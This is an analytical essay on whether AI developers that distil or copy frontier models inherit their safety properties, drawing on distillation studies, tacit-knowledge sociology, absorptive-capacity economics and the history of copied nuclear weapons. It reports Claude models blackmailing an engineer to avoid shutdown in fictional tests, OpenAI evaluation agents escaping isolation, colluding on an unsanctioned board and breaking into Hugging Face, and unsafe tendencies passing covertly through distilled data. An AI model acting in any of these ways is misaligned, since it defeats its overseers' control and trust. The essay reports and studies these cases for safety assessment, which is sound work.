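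A student can pick up unsafe tendencies the same way it picks up a liking for cats. König, Kazmi and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Subliminal Behavioral Transfer Ratios in Language Model Distillation*, measured how much of a teacher's unsafe behaviour transfers. They weakened a teacher's refusals by altering its internal activity, had it answer up to 1,000 harmless prompts, and trained a fresh copy of the same model on the answers. They then divided the increase in the student's harmful answers by the increase in the teacher's, so 0 means nothing transferred and 1 means everything did.

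At the strongest setting, the Qwen teacher went from answering 4% of harmful requests to 92%. Its student answered 60%, compared with 6% for a student of the unaltered teacher. The ratio of the student's increase to the teacher's is (60 − 6)/(92 − 4), or about 0.61. Llama-2 students hardly changed until the teacher answered more than 90% of harmful requests, and even then the ratio was 0.25 to 0.32. Each percentage is based on 100 test prompts, so the ratios are approximate.

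Researchers disagree about when subliminal learning happens. Nief and colleagues concluded that it depends on LoRA and found that it is fragile. One student that had acquired a preference for wolves named them half the time with the same opening instruction as in training, but only about 13% of the time with no instruction. Morgulis and Hewitt (2026), in *Subliminal Steering*, then produced the effect without LoRA by using a stronger method to bias the teacher.

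The newest results explain part of the disagreement. In *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning*, Feng, Springer and colleagues (2026) trained student models on 25,800 number lists from a teacher model with a preference for cats. A student trained with the smallest LoRA add-on named cats 87% of the time, while one that updated all its parameters did so 3% of the time. With far more data, though, students trained the second way also picked up the preference, so a company that trains on millions of answers can't assume that updating all the parameters protects it.

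The most important condition is that teacher and student start from the same base model. Cloud and colleagues considered this necessary for transfer through numbers, but Feng and colleagues found weak transfer between different base models.

### Whether rival companies meet the conditions

Rivals usually don't share a base model. Anthropic has not released Claude's weights, so a company that collects Claude's answers presumably uses them to train a model with a different base. The strong transfer seen with number lists is therefore unlikely between Anthropic and the laboratories it accuses. It is more plausible when a follower adapts an open-weight model and trains it on that model's answers, or when a company distils its own large model into a smaller one built on the same base.

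However, ordinary text can carry tendencies between unrelated models. *Towards Identifying the Dataset Biases Causing Phantom Transfer* (Jürß and Liò, 2026) discusses earlier experiments in which a teacher with a hidden preference, such as a fondness for the United Kingdom, answered everyday questions. The preference passed between model families such as Gemma and GPT even after the researchers removed every explicit mention of the subject. Feng and colleagues point to later work that found subtle traces of the preference in the text, which would explain why the models don't need to share a base.

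Agents, which carry out tasks by issuing commands, can also pass on habits of action. Dang, Xie and Younis (2026) report in *Subliminal Transfer of Unsafe Behaviors in AI Agent Distillation* that student models inherited a teacher's unsafe preference for certain actions from records that looked safe and contained none of the telltale keywords.

*Imprinting* (Tang and Yen, October 2026) comes closest to the situation of rival companies. Tang and Yen trained two versions of the model Qwen3-32B, one more willing to accept harm to people in pursuit of a goal and one less willing. Both versions answered ordinary science and reasoning questions, and the researchers kept only questions that every version could answer correctly. The resulting data contained no harmful requests or refusals.

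They trained three students, each with a different base model, on these answers. The students got better at the questions and also moved towards their teacher's attitude to harm. In one test, the students acted as managers and chose between a business goal and avoiding a stated risk to people. Students based on IBM's Granite model avoided the harm 28% of the time after learning from the harm-accepting teacher and 52% of the time after learning from the harm-avoiding one. For Qwen2.5-7B the figures were 31% and 59%. The effect was weaker with a Mistral model as the teacher, and the Granite student then showed almost no difference.

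About 2% of the tokens carried part of the signal. These were places where the two teachers would have chosen different words, many of them ordinary words such as "how". When the researchers ignored these tokens in training, the gap between the two Granite students shrank by 59% and that between the two Qwen students by 29%. Paraphrasing the answers with another model did not remove the gap, so a follower can't reliably clean its data by paraphrasing.

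Later safety training did not fully remove it either. Tang and Yen trained some students to prefer the safer of two answers. This made them more careful, but those taught by the harm-accepting model were still less careful than those taught by the original Qwen3-32B. When students were instead trained to imitate example answers from a safety dataset, their harm avoidance fell below 8%, and they answered at least 60% of the harmful requests on HarmBench. A developer's statement that it added safety training after distillation is therefore weak evidence unless the developer also measured the effect.

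*Imprinting* found no consistent difference on HarmBench or SORRY-Bench between students of the two teachers. This is awkward for an assessor because a follower's model could pick up some of an originator's caution about harming people and still answer openly harmful requests, or refuse those requests and make reckless choices as an agent. The experiments used teachers with deliberately opposed attitudes and students of about 8 billion parameters that learned from one teacher at a time. Commercial developers mix many sources and train for much longer, which may weaken the effect.

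### What an assessor may infer

An assessor cannot tell whether a model has safeguards just from knowing that it was distilled. Anthropic's claim that its safeguards are unlikely to survive distillation is reasonable for a model that learned only coding and reasoning from Claude and had no safety training before or afterwards. Outsiders rarely know whether a particular product fits that description.

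The assessor can ask the developer for refusal rates measured just before and just after distillation, using the same prompts and format. The developer should also be able to say how many refusals remained in its data after filtering and whether the starting model had refusal training. If it added safety training later, it should have results showing whether that training helped. If refusal rates fell and the developer can explain what it changed in response, it has learned something about its own safeguards that it could not have copied from the teacher.

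## Estimate what there is to learn and how much the follower can absorb

A follower that didn't gain safety understanding by copying a model can still get it from the originator's papers and staff, or work it out for itself. How much it learns depends on what the originator knows, how much of that reaches the follower, and whether the follower's engineers have the background to use it. Sociologists and economists have studied the same problem in laboratories and manufacturing firms.

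### What written instructions leave out

The chemist Michael Polanyi, who introduced the idea of tacit knowledge, said that we can know more than we can tell. In *The TEA Set* (1974), the sociologist Harry Collins looked for such knowledge among physicists by following laboratories that were trying to build a TEA laser, a gas laser that works at ordinary air pressure. A Canadian defence laboratory first ran one in 1968, kept it secret and announced it in 1970. By the summer of 1971, seven British laboratories had built one or were trying to. The equipment cost only £500 to £2,000, and anyone who had built the simplest version could build another in a few days.

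None of the scientists Collins spoke to had built the laser from written sources alone, though several had tried. Those who succeeded had first visited or phoned a laboratory with a working laser, or exchanged staff with one. One group built what looked to them like an exact copy of a working laser, but couldn't get it to run and gave up.

Some of the gaps in the written accounts were deliberate. A member of the Canadian laboratory told Collins that a published article always includes enough to show that you have done the work, but never enough for anyone else to repeat it. Other scientists answered visitors' questions truthfully but volunteered nothing. The most helpful British source was a government laboratory so far ahead of the universities that it had little to fear from them. AI originators are only a few months ahead of their followers and sell to the same customers, so they have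 less reason to share what they know.

Other gaps arose because the successful laboratories didn't know what made their own lasers work. One laser depended on the inductance of its transformer, which people at the time thought insignificant. Laboratories also passed on requirements that turned out to be unnecessary. One gave out equations for the shape of the electrodes and gave the impression that builders had to machine them very precisely. Another laboratory found this impossible, but a third shaped its electrodes roughly with a file, an American one used lengths of aluminium banister rail, and both of those lasers worked. A follower that copies an originator's safety procedure can similarly miss a step that nobody wrote down, or spend months on an unnecessary one.

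Collins also heard of two failed attempts to learn from people who had all the details but had never built the laser. A developer that learns about safety from another follower may have the same trouble, unless that follower has done the safety work itself.

The physicists did have one advantage over AI developers, because they could see whether their laser fired. A missing safety precaution may cause no visible trouble until someone exploits the gap, so a follower can wrongly believe it has copied a safeguard.

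The comparison with lasers has limits. Collins acknowledged picking a field that suited his argument because it was new and experimental. Much of the craft of training a model is also in code and logs, which a follower can copy exactly if it gets them. AI know-how is therefore probably easier to write down than laser know-how, although code doesn't always record why someone wrote it that way. In another field, Western physicists needed about 20 years to repeat some Russian measurements of sapphire crystals, and *Tacit Knowledge, Trust and the Q of Sapphire* (Collins, 2001) attributes at least part of that delay to tacit knowledge. Sociologists have made a similar argument about the design of nuclear weapons.

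### Absorptive capacity

Economists call an organisation's ability to recognise, take in and use other people's knowledge its absorptive capacity. *Absorptive Capacity* (Cohen and Levinthal, 1990) argues that this ability depends largely on what the organisation already knows. The argument is based partly on studies of students. In one, students who already knew the programming language Pascal learned LISP much more effectively than those who learned LISP first. In another, nearly all the students wrote new programs by imitating examples, and their success depended on how well they understood why the examples worked. Similarly, an AI developer's success in imitating a safety recipe is likely to depend on how well it understands why the recipe works.

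Cohen and Levinthal (1989), in *Innovation and Learning*, had earlier expressed the idea as an equation for the knowledge a firm gains:

$$z_i = M_i + \gamma_i\left(\theta \sum_{j \neq i} M_j + T\right)$$

Here $z_i$ is the new knowledge that firm $i$ gains, and $M_i$ is its own research. $\sum_{j \neq i} M_j$ is the research of all other firms in the industry, and $\theta$ (between 0 and 1) is the spillover, the share of that research that becomes available to others. $T$ is knowledge from outside the industry, such as universities and government laboratories. $\gamma_i$ (between 0 and 1) is the firm's absorptive capacity, the share of the available knowledge from outside the firm that it can use. *Absorptive capacity, R&D spillovers, and public policy* (Leahy and Neary, 2007) gives the same relation in different notation and without $T$.

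Because $\gamma_i$ multiplies everything in the brackets, a firm with no absorptive capacity learns nothing from others, however much they publish. Absorptive capacity grows as the firm does more research of its own. It falls as outside knowledge becomes harder to use because it is complex, poorly written down, or produced for purposes other than the firm's own. A fast-moving field also takes more staff to follow, and all of this applies to AI safety.

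An assessor can turn the equation into four questions about a follower's safety knowledge:

- How much do the originators know ($M_j$)?
- How much of it gets out ($\theta$)?
- How much of that can the follower take in ($\gamma_i$)?
- How much does the follower find out for itself ($M_i$)?

Universities and government institutes, which $T$ covers, can make up for some of what companies keep to themselves, but the follower still needs the capacity to use their work.

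Hiring helps less than a company might expect. Cohen and Levinthal note that new technical staff take time to learn a firm's routines, and that their colleagues need enough background to understand the newcomers. A single safety researcher who reads every paper will change little if the engineers who run the training can't follow the advice. Cohen and Levinthal also describe lockout, which happens when a firm stops investing in a fast-moving field. The firm can no longer tell which developments matter, so it sees no reason to start investing again, and catching up becomes more expensive every year.

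The evidence for the theory is mostly indirect. Cohen and Levinthal studied research spending at 318 American manufacturing firms from 1975 to 1977. They expected spending to respond more strongly to opportunities in basic science than in applied science, because basic research is less tailored to a firm's needs and so takes more preparation to use. This pattern held for every applied field except computer science, which they thought might be an exception because it was moving so fast. They inferred the firms' learning from this spending rather than measuring it directly. Leahy and Neary list later studies that support the theory, including one of industries in thirteen OECD countries.

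*R&D/Returns Causality* offers a different explanation, that firms that do a lot of research may be more able. It also raises the question of what a firm that does half of an industry's research could learn from rivals that each do 5%. That question matters less for AI followers, which are trying to learn from companies ahead of them. But the paper still gives a good reason not to treat a large safety budget as proof that a company can use what it reads.

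### A worked example

All the numbers in this example are invented. Suppose that a follower does 32 units of research on capability and 2 on safety, where a unit might be a year's work by five people. Suppose also that the share of outside knowledge it can use follows a simple rule:

$$\gamma = \frac{M}{M + d}$$

Here $M$ is the follower's own research in the field and $d$ is how hard the outside knowledge is to use. In both fields, $d$ is 8. The formula is a rearrangement of a rule that the economist Martin proposed in 2002, as described by Leahy and Neary.

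| | Capability | Safety |
|---|---|---|
| Follower's own research ($M_i$) | 32 | 2 |
| Other companies' research ($\sum M_j$) | 160 | 60 |
| Share that gets out ($\theta$) | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Knowledge from outside the industry ($T$) | 20 | 20 |
| Outside knowledge available | 100 | 50 |
| Share the follower can use ($\gamma_i$) | 0.8 | 0.2 |
| Total knowledge gained ($z_i$) | 112 | 12 |

Twice as much outside knowledge is available on capability as on safety, but the follower ends up knowing more than nine times as much about capability. If the other companies published all their safety research, the follower's safety total would rise from 12 units to 18. With these numbers, it would gain more by doubling its own safety research from 2 units to 4. That would raise the total to about 21, because the follower could then use a third of what was already public.

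Suppose safety knowledge becomes harder to apply, perhaps because models start to work as agents and the old tests no longer fit. If $d$ for safety rises from 8 to 18, the share of outside safety knowledge that the follower can use falls by half, from 20% to 10%. For a company with 32 units of safety research, the share falls only from 80% to 64%, because the company has more background for interpreting new findings. It could therefore use more than six times as much outside safety knowledge as the follower, up from four times. The follower's capability research is unaffected, so its safety knowledge also falls further behind its capability knowledge.

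Cohen and Levinthal assumed that a firm's own research always matters more to its absorptive capacity as outside knowledge gets harder to use. Leahy and Neary object that this can't be true when the knowledge is almost impossible to absorb. The assumption also fails for a small team in the example, where one more unit of safety research would let the follower use another 3.6 units of outside knowledge at the lower difficulty but only 2.1 at the higher one. The follower therefore has less incentive to start its own safety research when it is furthest behind, which is how a company could end up locked out.

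The example treats capability and safety as separate fields, which probably makes the follower look worse than it is. Engineers who know how to fine-tune and test a model have some of the background that safety research requires. If 8 of the 32 units of capability research also counted as preparation for safety work, the follower could use 56% of the outside safety knowledge instead of 20%. An assessor should find out whether the capability engineers ever work on safety problems.

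### What the originators know

Originators have found some methods that work, but they often don't know in advance which methods will work or why. The most detailed public example is Anthropic's work on its Claude 4 models, which sometimes took seriously harmful actions in fictional tests, such as blackmailing an engineer to avoid being shut down. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) reports that Anthropic did not at first know what caused this or which fixes would also work in cases it had not caught.

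The company's researchers considered three explanations: the safety training had accidentally rewarded the behaviour, other training had caused it, or the safety training had left a gap. They now think a gap was largely responsible. Nearly all the safety training consisted of chats, while in the tests the model acted as an agent with tools. The same training had been good enough when people mostly used the models for chat.

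Training the model on about 10,000 examples of good behaviour in situations very like the tests was an obvious first remedy, but it reduced the rate of bad behaviour only from 22% to 15%. When the example answers also discussed the ethics of the situation, the rate fell to about 3%, and with more data to about 1%.

A much smaller set of examples, in which a user faces the dilemma and Claude gives advice, worked equally well and led to better results on a broader assessment of the model's behaviour. Training on cases like the tests had improved scores on those tests but not on other audits. Kutasov and colleagues call this kind of training risky because it makes bad behaviour harder to detect without removing much of it. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was trained this way, almost never blackmailed anyone in the tests, but it misbehaved far more often than Claude Opus 4.5 in unfamiliar situations.

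A follower could easily repeat the mistake. It could read about the blackmail tests, write a few thousand similar cases and train its model on them until the model passed. The model would then have an excellent score, but the follower would have very little idea how it behaves in other situations.

Anthropic's newer methods haven't solved the problem either. In December 2026, Jack Lindsey of the company's interpretability team, which studies what happens inside models, wrote in *Interpretability team priorities update* that alignment training "often generalizes poorly". Efforts to shape Claude's character often changed its behaviour only in narrow contexts.

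Originators can also misjudge how their models will behave in their own tests. In July 2026, OpenAI ran a cybersecurity evaluation on agents it thought were isolated, and some of them broke into Hugging Face. The evaluation group METR investigated and reported in August that about 1,200 agents had communicated on an unsanctioned message board and about 700 had joined the attack. Most seemed to be trying to find out how OpenAI scored the evaluation. OpenAI called the break-in a "warning shot". The UK AI Security Institute reported in December that frontier models are becoming harder to monitor.

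So $M_j$ is smaller than one might expect from an originator's reputation. But an originator's knowledge also includes failures like these. Anthropic can now explain why a good score on its blackmail test proved little, and OpenAI knows that agents it believed to be isolated found a way to communicate. A follower that has run neither kind of test would have to learn these lessons from the two companies' accounts.

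### How much of it gets out

Originators publish a good deal. Many release a system card with each new model, which describes the tests they ran and the results. They also publish safety frameworks, which state what precautions a company will take if a model becomes dangerous in a particular way. In January 2026 Anthropic released *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026), a long document on how Claude should behave. Anthropic describes it as a thorough explanation of the company's intentions and the reasons for them, so some know-why is publicly available.

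The constitution gives Anthropic's reasons for wanting Claude to behave in certain ways. Anthropic has also published useful detail on the separate problem of getting a model to behave that way. Kutasov and colleagues found that a model learned the constitution better from documents written in the style of ordinary text than from chats containing the same information. Training on documents about the constitution, together with stories about well-behaved AIs, reduced the rate of blackmail in the tests from 65% to 19%. Kutasov and colleagues also warn that a model may learn to recite the constitution without acting on it.

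In some cases a follower can even download the code. Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026), most of them at Anthropic or on its fellowship programme, published a paper and code for a method that trains a model on documents about its intended behaviour before the usual alignment training. Two models given identical alignment training could still end up with different values, depending on which documents they had been trained on earlier. A follower that copied only the later stage could not tell from its data why its model turned out differently.

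When originators publish what they've learned about safety, they often do so late. Anthropic had improved its safety training by the time it released Claude Opus 4.5 in November 2025, but it didn't publish *Teaching Claude Why*, which describes the improvements, until May 2026. A developer six months behind would have been finishing its own equivalent of Opus 4.5 around then.

The public accounts are also incomplete. Kutasov and colleagues mention that "more prosaic improvements" to data and training contributed to the better results, but they concentrate on the techniques that surprised them. The routine improvements may matter just as much to a company starting from nothing. Originators also have good reason to withhold some knowledge. A list of the questions that got past a bioweapons filter would help a follower repair its own filter, but it would also help an attacker. The spillover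 is therefore probably larger for methods of shaping a model's character than for defences against deliberate misuse, and an assessor should estimate the two separately.

### Signs that a follower can use it

Nobody can measure $\gamma_i$ directly, but a company with real capacity for safety research should leave evidence, and published work is the easiest to find. National publication figures give only rough background. The Emerging Technology Observatory, a data project at CSET, estimated in 2024 that safety made up about 2% of AI research articles published between 2017 and 2022, and that more of these had American authors than Chinese ones. A follower in a country with many safety researchers has more people to hire and consult, but those researchers may all work at universities and never speak to the follower's engineers.

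Comparisons between companies are more useful. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on AI risk, graded eight companies in its *AI Safety Index* of December 2025. Anthropic and OpenAI received a C+ and Google DeepMind a C. Low grades went to both American and Chinese companies. xAI and Meta in the United States received a D, as did Z.ai and DeepSeek in China, and China's Alibaba received a D-minus. The index relies heavily on what companies disclose, so it could underrate a secretive company with good researchers or overrate one that discloses a lot. The grades may also be out of date, since they are a year old and these companies release several models a year.

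A paper is better evidence of a company's understanding if its own employees did the experiments on its own models. An assessor should check who wrote the paper and whether they still work there, since people who leave take much of what they learned with them. Headcounts can be misleading, because a company may count as safety staff twenty people who screen answers for politically forbidden topics and have never studied how a model behaves as an agent. It also helps to ask what share of the research staff and computing power goes to safety, and what the safety staff found out in the past six months.

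The most convincing sign of understanding is a result the follower has reproduced. An assessor could ask the follower to repeat Anthropic's experiment on a small scale by training a copy of its model on cases like those in one of its own safety tests, then measuring the copy's behaviour on very different cases. A capable team should be able to predict what might go wrong, choose suitable comparisons and explain a surprising result. Its numbers don't have to match Anthropic's, because the models differ. A team that gets a different result and can explain why shows more understanding than one that only reports the published figure.

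### Whether the theory fits AI safety

Cohen and Levinthal wrote about knowledge that firms want because it makes them money. Some safety knowledge is profitable in this way. Banks won't buy an agent that a malicious email can hijack, so a developer that sells to banks has a reason to learn how to prevent it. But if someone uses a model to make a weapon, most of the harm falls on people who never paid for the model. A follower could have all the background it needs to learn about that risk and still choose not to, so low spending on safety research doesn't prove that its staff are incapable.

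Clean technology raises the same difficulty, because everyone benefits from lower emissions. Aghion and Jaravel point out in *Knowledge Spillovers, Innovation and Growth* that poorer countries must invest in their own technical abilities before they can adopt clean technologies invented in richer ones. They regard it as an open question whether inventions elsewhere will give these countries enough reason to invest. They also argue that when absorptive capacity is very low, more outside knowledge may not increase the incentive to build it. If the same is true of AI safety, publishing more papers will do little for the weakest followers unless customers or regulators also give them a reason to read the papers.

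The theory also dates from a time when only people could supply know-how. AI assistants can now explain papers, write code and run experiments, which might let a small team use far more outside knowledge than its size suggests. Anthropic's work gives this some support. Kutasov and colleagues had Claude write the ethical dilemmas, draft the answers and then rewrite them to fit the constitution. The rewriting mattered most, since without it the rate of bad behaviour after training was 19% instead of about 1%.

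People still had to make judgements that the assistant could not be trusted to make. The researchers chose Claude Sonnet 4 over the larger Claude Opus 4 because they had found Opus more prone to the behaviour they were trying to remove. They also tried selecting training examples with a model that Anthropic used to score answers, but this worked worse than their other filter. They think the scoring model, like Claude itself, was poor at recognising good behaviour in these situations. A follower that relied on an assistant with the same weakness might never notice it.

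An assistant that has only read about safety research also resembles the people in Collins's study who had all the details of the laser but had never built one. The comparison is weaker for an agent that runs experiments and learns from the results. But the follower's staff may not understand what the agent found, and the company could lose access to the agent if it belongs to a rival. An assessor can let the staff use their assistants during the reproduction exercise, then ask the staff to explain, without help, why they chose each comparison and what result would have changed their minds.

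## Compare with copied nuclear weapons and warplanes

Governments have copied one another's weapons for much longer than companies have copied AI models. In several cases historians know what the follower received, how long it took to build a working copy, and what accidents it had along the way.

### The Soviet copy of the American bomb

In June 1945 Klaus Fuchs, a German-born physicist on the British team at the Los Alamos laboratory in New Mexico, gave a Soviet courier a description of the plutonium bomb that the United States would soon drop on Nagasaki. In this bomb, a shell of explosives squeezes a plutonium core until it is dense enough for a runaway chain reaction. Lavrenti Beria, who directed the Soviet bomb project, received a detailed plan in October, according to Atomic Archive's *The Soviet Program Takes Root*.

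A chapter of *Knowing Machines* (MacKenzie 1996), written with Graham Spinardi and first published in 1995, describes the Soviet effort to copy the bomb. Yuli Khariton, who led the Soviet designers, was already working on his own design but decided it was safer to copy one that worked. When he asked for 70 people, officials questioned why he needed so many, but he eventually needed many times that number. The copy took four years, slightly longer than the original, and the Soviets first tested it on 29 August 1949.

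Fuchs's papers described the bomb, but the Soviet team still had to work out how to make many of its parts. Chemical engineers had to learn to cast large blocks of explosive without flaws and then check that the charges detonated evenly. The circuit that set off all the charges at the same instant was so troublesome that the project brought in a senior engineer to lead that work. Khariton said his team had to repeat all the American calculations and experiments.

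Khariton had a reason to stress his team's contribution. In *The Khariton version*, he and Smirnov were answering claims that Soviet intelligence, not Soviet physicists, had produced the bomb. *Nuclear Espionage and AI Governance* argues that spying most likely sped up the work, but that the Soviet Union could have built a bomb within a few years without it.

The four years also included building the industry to produce plutonium, and MacKenzie and Spinardi concede that nobody can tell how long the design work alone would have taken. Similarly, in AI, a follower that lacks chips can look as if it lacks knowledge.

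### Whether a bomb can be built from documents

MacKenzie and Spinardi argue that designing a nuclear weapon depends on tacit knowledge, so a follower has to recreate much of the originator's skill. They note that in 1942 Robert Oppenheimer, the future director of Los Alamos, thought about six theoretical physicists could solve the design problems. Three years later the laboratory had a technical staff of around 3,000, mostly because the practical engineering had turned out to be much harder than expected from the physics.

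They also compare the programmes that followed. The dates in the table are theirs, and some of the starting dates are approximate.

| Country | Work began | First atomic test | First hydrogen bomb test | Help with the bomb's design |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 1942 | 1945 | 1952 | Early British research |
| Soviet Union | 1945 | 1949 | 1953 | Fuchs's description |
| Britain | 1947 | 1952 | 1957 | Staff who had worked at Los Alamos |
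| France | 1955 | 1960 | 1968 | None known |
| China | 1955 | 1964 | 1967 | Fragments of Soviet data |

Every follower took longer than the United States to reach a first test, although all of them knew a bomb was possible. Britain is the most surprising case, because more than twenty of its scientists had worked at Los Alamos, some in central roles. They wrote a manual from memory when they came home. But none of them knew how to make a crucible that could hold molten plutonium without reacting with it, because that had been somebody else's job. An AI company that hires a few of an originator's engineers can expect similar gaps.

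Pakistan had trouble even with a design that China had already tested. American officials told reporters that China had handed over detailed plans, and that Pakistani engineers still needed several years to master the implosion system.

However, as far as MacKenzie and Spinardi could establish, every country after the United States succeeded with its first test. The embarrassing failures happened at Livermore, a second US weapons laboratory founded in 1952. Its staff could consult Los Alamos's diagrams and data, yet their first two bombs fizzled, and one left its test tower standing. Livermore had deliberately tried a new core material, uranium hydride, instead of copying Los Alamos's design. Its failures are therefore better evidence that changing a design is risky than that copying one is difficult. AI followers often change what they copy, for example by retraining a downloaded model for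 a new task.

Nautilus' *How Three Students Designed an Atomic Bomb* (2026) describes the American government's Nth Country Experiment, in which Livermore recruited three young physicists in 1964 because they knew nothing about nuclear weapons and asked them to design one from public sources. They worked part-time, starting in a university library. In 1967 they submitted a design that a Livermore weapons designer later told them would have produced an explosion on the scale of Hiroshima. Nautilus concludes that the real obstacle for a new nuclear power is getting plutonium or enriched uranium, not scientific knowledge.

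The experiment is good evidence that capable outsiders can produce a credible design without an apprenticeship. It is weaker evidence about building a bomb, because nobody built the one they designed. The three physicists also had help that a small country would lack. When they wanted to run a test, they described it in writing, and experienced bomb designers sent them the calculated result. Those results would have exposed mistakes that the physicists could not have found through library research.

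In *Tacit Knowledge as a Factor in the Proliferation of WMD*, a 2013 article in a CIA journal, Dennis concludes that missing know-how probably won't stop a weapons programme, but will make it fail more often at first, cost more and take longer. This conclusion fits both sets of evidence.

### China after the Soviet advisers left

China received more help than the Soviet Union had, but less of it concerned the bomb itself. The Soviet Union supplied a nuclear reactor and design data for a uranium plant, and trained thousands of Chinese nuclear engineers. It also promised a prototype bomb in a 1957 agreement but never delivered one. Two Soviet weapons designers came to China, but their hosts remembered them as "mute monks who would read but not speak".

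The Soviet Union withdrew its experts in 1960. The two designers shredded their papers before leaving, but the Chinese could still read the pieces and found useful data on implosion. China tested its first bomb four years later. Its engineers struggled with much the same problems as earlier programmes, including moulding the explosives and preventing bubbles in the uranium castings. They also chose a uranium core, whereas the Soviet Union, Britain and France had all started with plutonium, so the Chinese were not simply following someone else's plan.

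The programme continued after the withdrawal because China had kept the trained engineers. China then went from an atomic bomb to a hydrogen bomb in three years, compared with seven for the United States. MacKenzie and Spinardi suggest that tacit knowledge may matter less for this second step. China probably also benefited from having staff who had already built and tested a bomb. An AI follower that loses access to an originator's models may recover in the same way if its engineers learned enough while they had access.

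### Making a bomb work and making it safe

A copied bomb that explodes on command may still explode by accident. Britain changed the American design for safety. The Americans had assembled the Nagasaki bomb on the ground, but the British thought it too dangerous for a bomber to take off with a complete weapon, so they planned to finish the assembly in flight. They then worried that the core might start a chain reaction while the crew were putting it together, and in September 1950 William Penney, who led the project, changed the design of the bomb's centre.

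A further change in 1951 left a gap around the core, which made the implosion more powerful but also more sensitive to small imperfections. The British could not cast the explosives to the exact shape, so they filled the spaces with adhesive tape. They were not sure the bomb would tolerate such imperfections until trials a few months before the test. Britain, the follower, had noticed a hazard that the originator had accepted in wartime, and understood enough to redesign the bomb, though with difficulty.

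Iraq shows what can happen when a follower has less skill. Before the 1991 Gulf War, its weapons program had bought advanced equipment and computer programs but had few experienced people. Its engineers were probably designing a warhead for a Scud missile, which could carry much less explosive than the early American bombs used. They seem to have doubted that so little explosive could produce a strong, even implosion, and their design compensated with a core that was already close to a chain reaction. Western experts thought a fire or a minor knock might set it off, and one inspector said he wouldn't want to be around if it fell off a desk.

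The Iraqi engineers may have understood this danger and accepted it. Either way, they made up for a lack of skill by giving up a margin of safety, which a test of whether the bomb exploded would not have shown. An AI developer that doesn't know how to stop a safeguard from slowing its model down could similarly remove the safeguard, and the model would then score better on every test of speed.

### Accidents with nuclear material

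When enough plutonium or enriched uranium collects in one place, it can start an accidental chain reaction, called a criticality accident. This seldom causes an explosion like a bomb's, but it releases a burst of radiation that can kill anyone nearby. *A Review of Criticality Accidents* (McLaughlin, Monahan and colleagues, 2000), a joint project of Los Alamos and Russian specialists, describes 60 such accidents. The table counts them by country, with Soviet accidents under Russia.

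| | United States | Russia | Other countries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accidents in processing plants | 7 | 13 | 2 |
| Deaths in those accidents | 2 | 5 | 2 |
| Accidents in experiments and research reactors | 26 | 6 | 6 |
| Deaths in those accidents | 5 | 5 | 2 |

Russia had nearly twice as many accidents in its plants as the United States, but the United States had more than four times as many in experiments and research reactors. Only the plant figures would fit the idea that a follower copies the product without learning to make it safely. These are counts, not rates, so the country that ran more experiments would have more accidents even if both countries' experiments were equally safe.

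Seven of the thirteen Russian plant accidents happened at Mayak, the complex in the Urals that made plutonium for the first Soviet bombs. In the first, in March 1953, workers combined plutonium solution from two vessels in a third, which ended up with 842 grams of plutonium when the limit was 500 per vessel. Mayak's rules also required every second vessel in one row to stay empty, so that neighbouring vessels could not set off a reaction between them, but the staff were using two of the vessels that should have been empty. They had no training in criticality, and the building had no alarm for it.

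When the solution foamed and grew hot, the workers pumped it back where it had come from. The reaction did not restart, but only because some of the solution had escaped into a trap in the pumping system. Mayak had written safety rules in 1953, but the people who had to apply them did not know what they were for.

The American plants had their first accident in 1958, more than a decade after they began making bomb material, while Russia's Mayak plant had its first within about five years of starting up. After that the two countries' records were more alike, with each having about one plant accident a year around 1960 and the rate falling to about one every ten years from the mid-1960s. The Russian plants did become safer, but they learned largely from their own accidents. They had originally used large, wide vessels to maximise production, and by 1968 they had replaced more than 95% of these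 with vessels whose shape makes a chain reaction much less likely.

The originator also repeated its mistakes. In August 1945 a Los Alamos physicist dropped a heavy brick onto a plutonium core and received a fatal dose of radiation. Nine months later a colleague had a fatal accident with the same core while showing visitors how to lower a metal shell over it by hand. Los Alamos later put a quarter of a mile between the operators and their experiments, so errors still happened but no longer harmed the people who made them. In Russia, two specialists died in an experiment with uranium in 1968 and a third died in another in 1997, though the dangers of working close to such assemblies had been known for decades.

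Safety knowledge did not automatically reach other plants in the originator's country either. In 1964 a worker died at a private uranium plant in Rhode Island that had been open for 131 days without a visit from a regulator.

The clearest example of missing know-why is a 1999 accident at a fuel plant in Tokaimura, Japan. Three workers were preparing a uranium solution, and the approved procedure was to store it in tall, narrow columns. Neutrons escape easily from a narrow column, so they are less likely to split more atoms and keep a reaction going. But the columns' taps were only about 10 centimetres above the floor, which made it awkward to fill the shipping containers. The workers instead used a wider tank that was easier to drain and had a stirrer. As they poured in the seventh batch, a chain reaction began, and it continued for nearly twenty hours. Two of the three men died.

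Their managers understood little more than they did. According to the plant's licence, a criticality accident was not a credible event, so the company had made no plans for one. The dangers of wide tanks had been in the published literature for decades, but nobody had connected that literature with the inconvenient columns.

### What else could explain the accidents

Plants in both countries worked under great pressure. McLaughlin and colleagues note that most of the accidents happened at the height of the Cold War, when governments put production first. They found that every plant accident had more than one cause and that equipment failure was never the main cause. A rushed follower can have more accidents than an originator with the same knowledge.

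The Soviet authorities were also willing to sacrifice people. According to Jewish Currents' *Soviet Oppenheimer*, Khariton acknowledged in 1993 that Gulag prisoners had built the town where his team designed the bomb, and indicated that this did not trouble him. Managers who think like this may fully understand a danger and still leave workers exposed to it. The number of plants and the amount of material each one handled also matter.

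Secrecy distorts the comparison most. The 1989 edition of the Los Alamos review described eight plant accidents, seven American and one British. The thirteen Russian accidents became public only after the Cold War, when Russian specialists began to work with Los Alamos, so a reader in 1989 could have wrongly concluded that Soviet plants were the safest in the world. Similarly, an AI developer that has reported no incidents may be careful, or may not publish them.

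The review covers no Chinese plants, so it can't show whether China's were safe. Some risks China took with finished weapons are publicly known. In a test in October 1966, it fired a missile with a live nuclear warhead across its own territory. In another test, in December 1971, a hydrogen bomb failed to drop from a Chinese aircraft, and the pilot landed with the bomb still attached.

The United States has a much longer record of accidents with finished weapons. The Defense Department has acknowledged 32 serious accidents involving nuclear weapons between 1950 and 1980. In one, a bomber broke up over North Carolina and dropped two hydrogen bombs, neither of which exploded. China has never published a comparable list, but it also had far fewer weapons and didn't keep nuclear-armed bombers in the air, as the United States did for years. The figures therefore can't show which country knew more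 about weapon safety.

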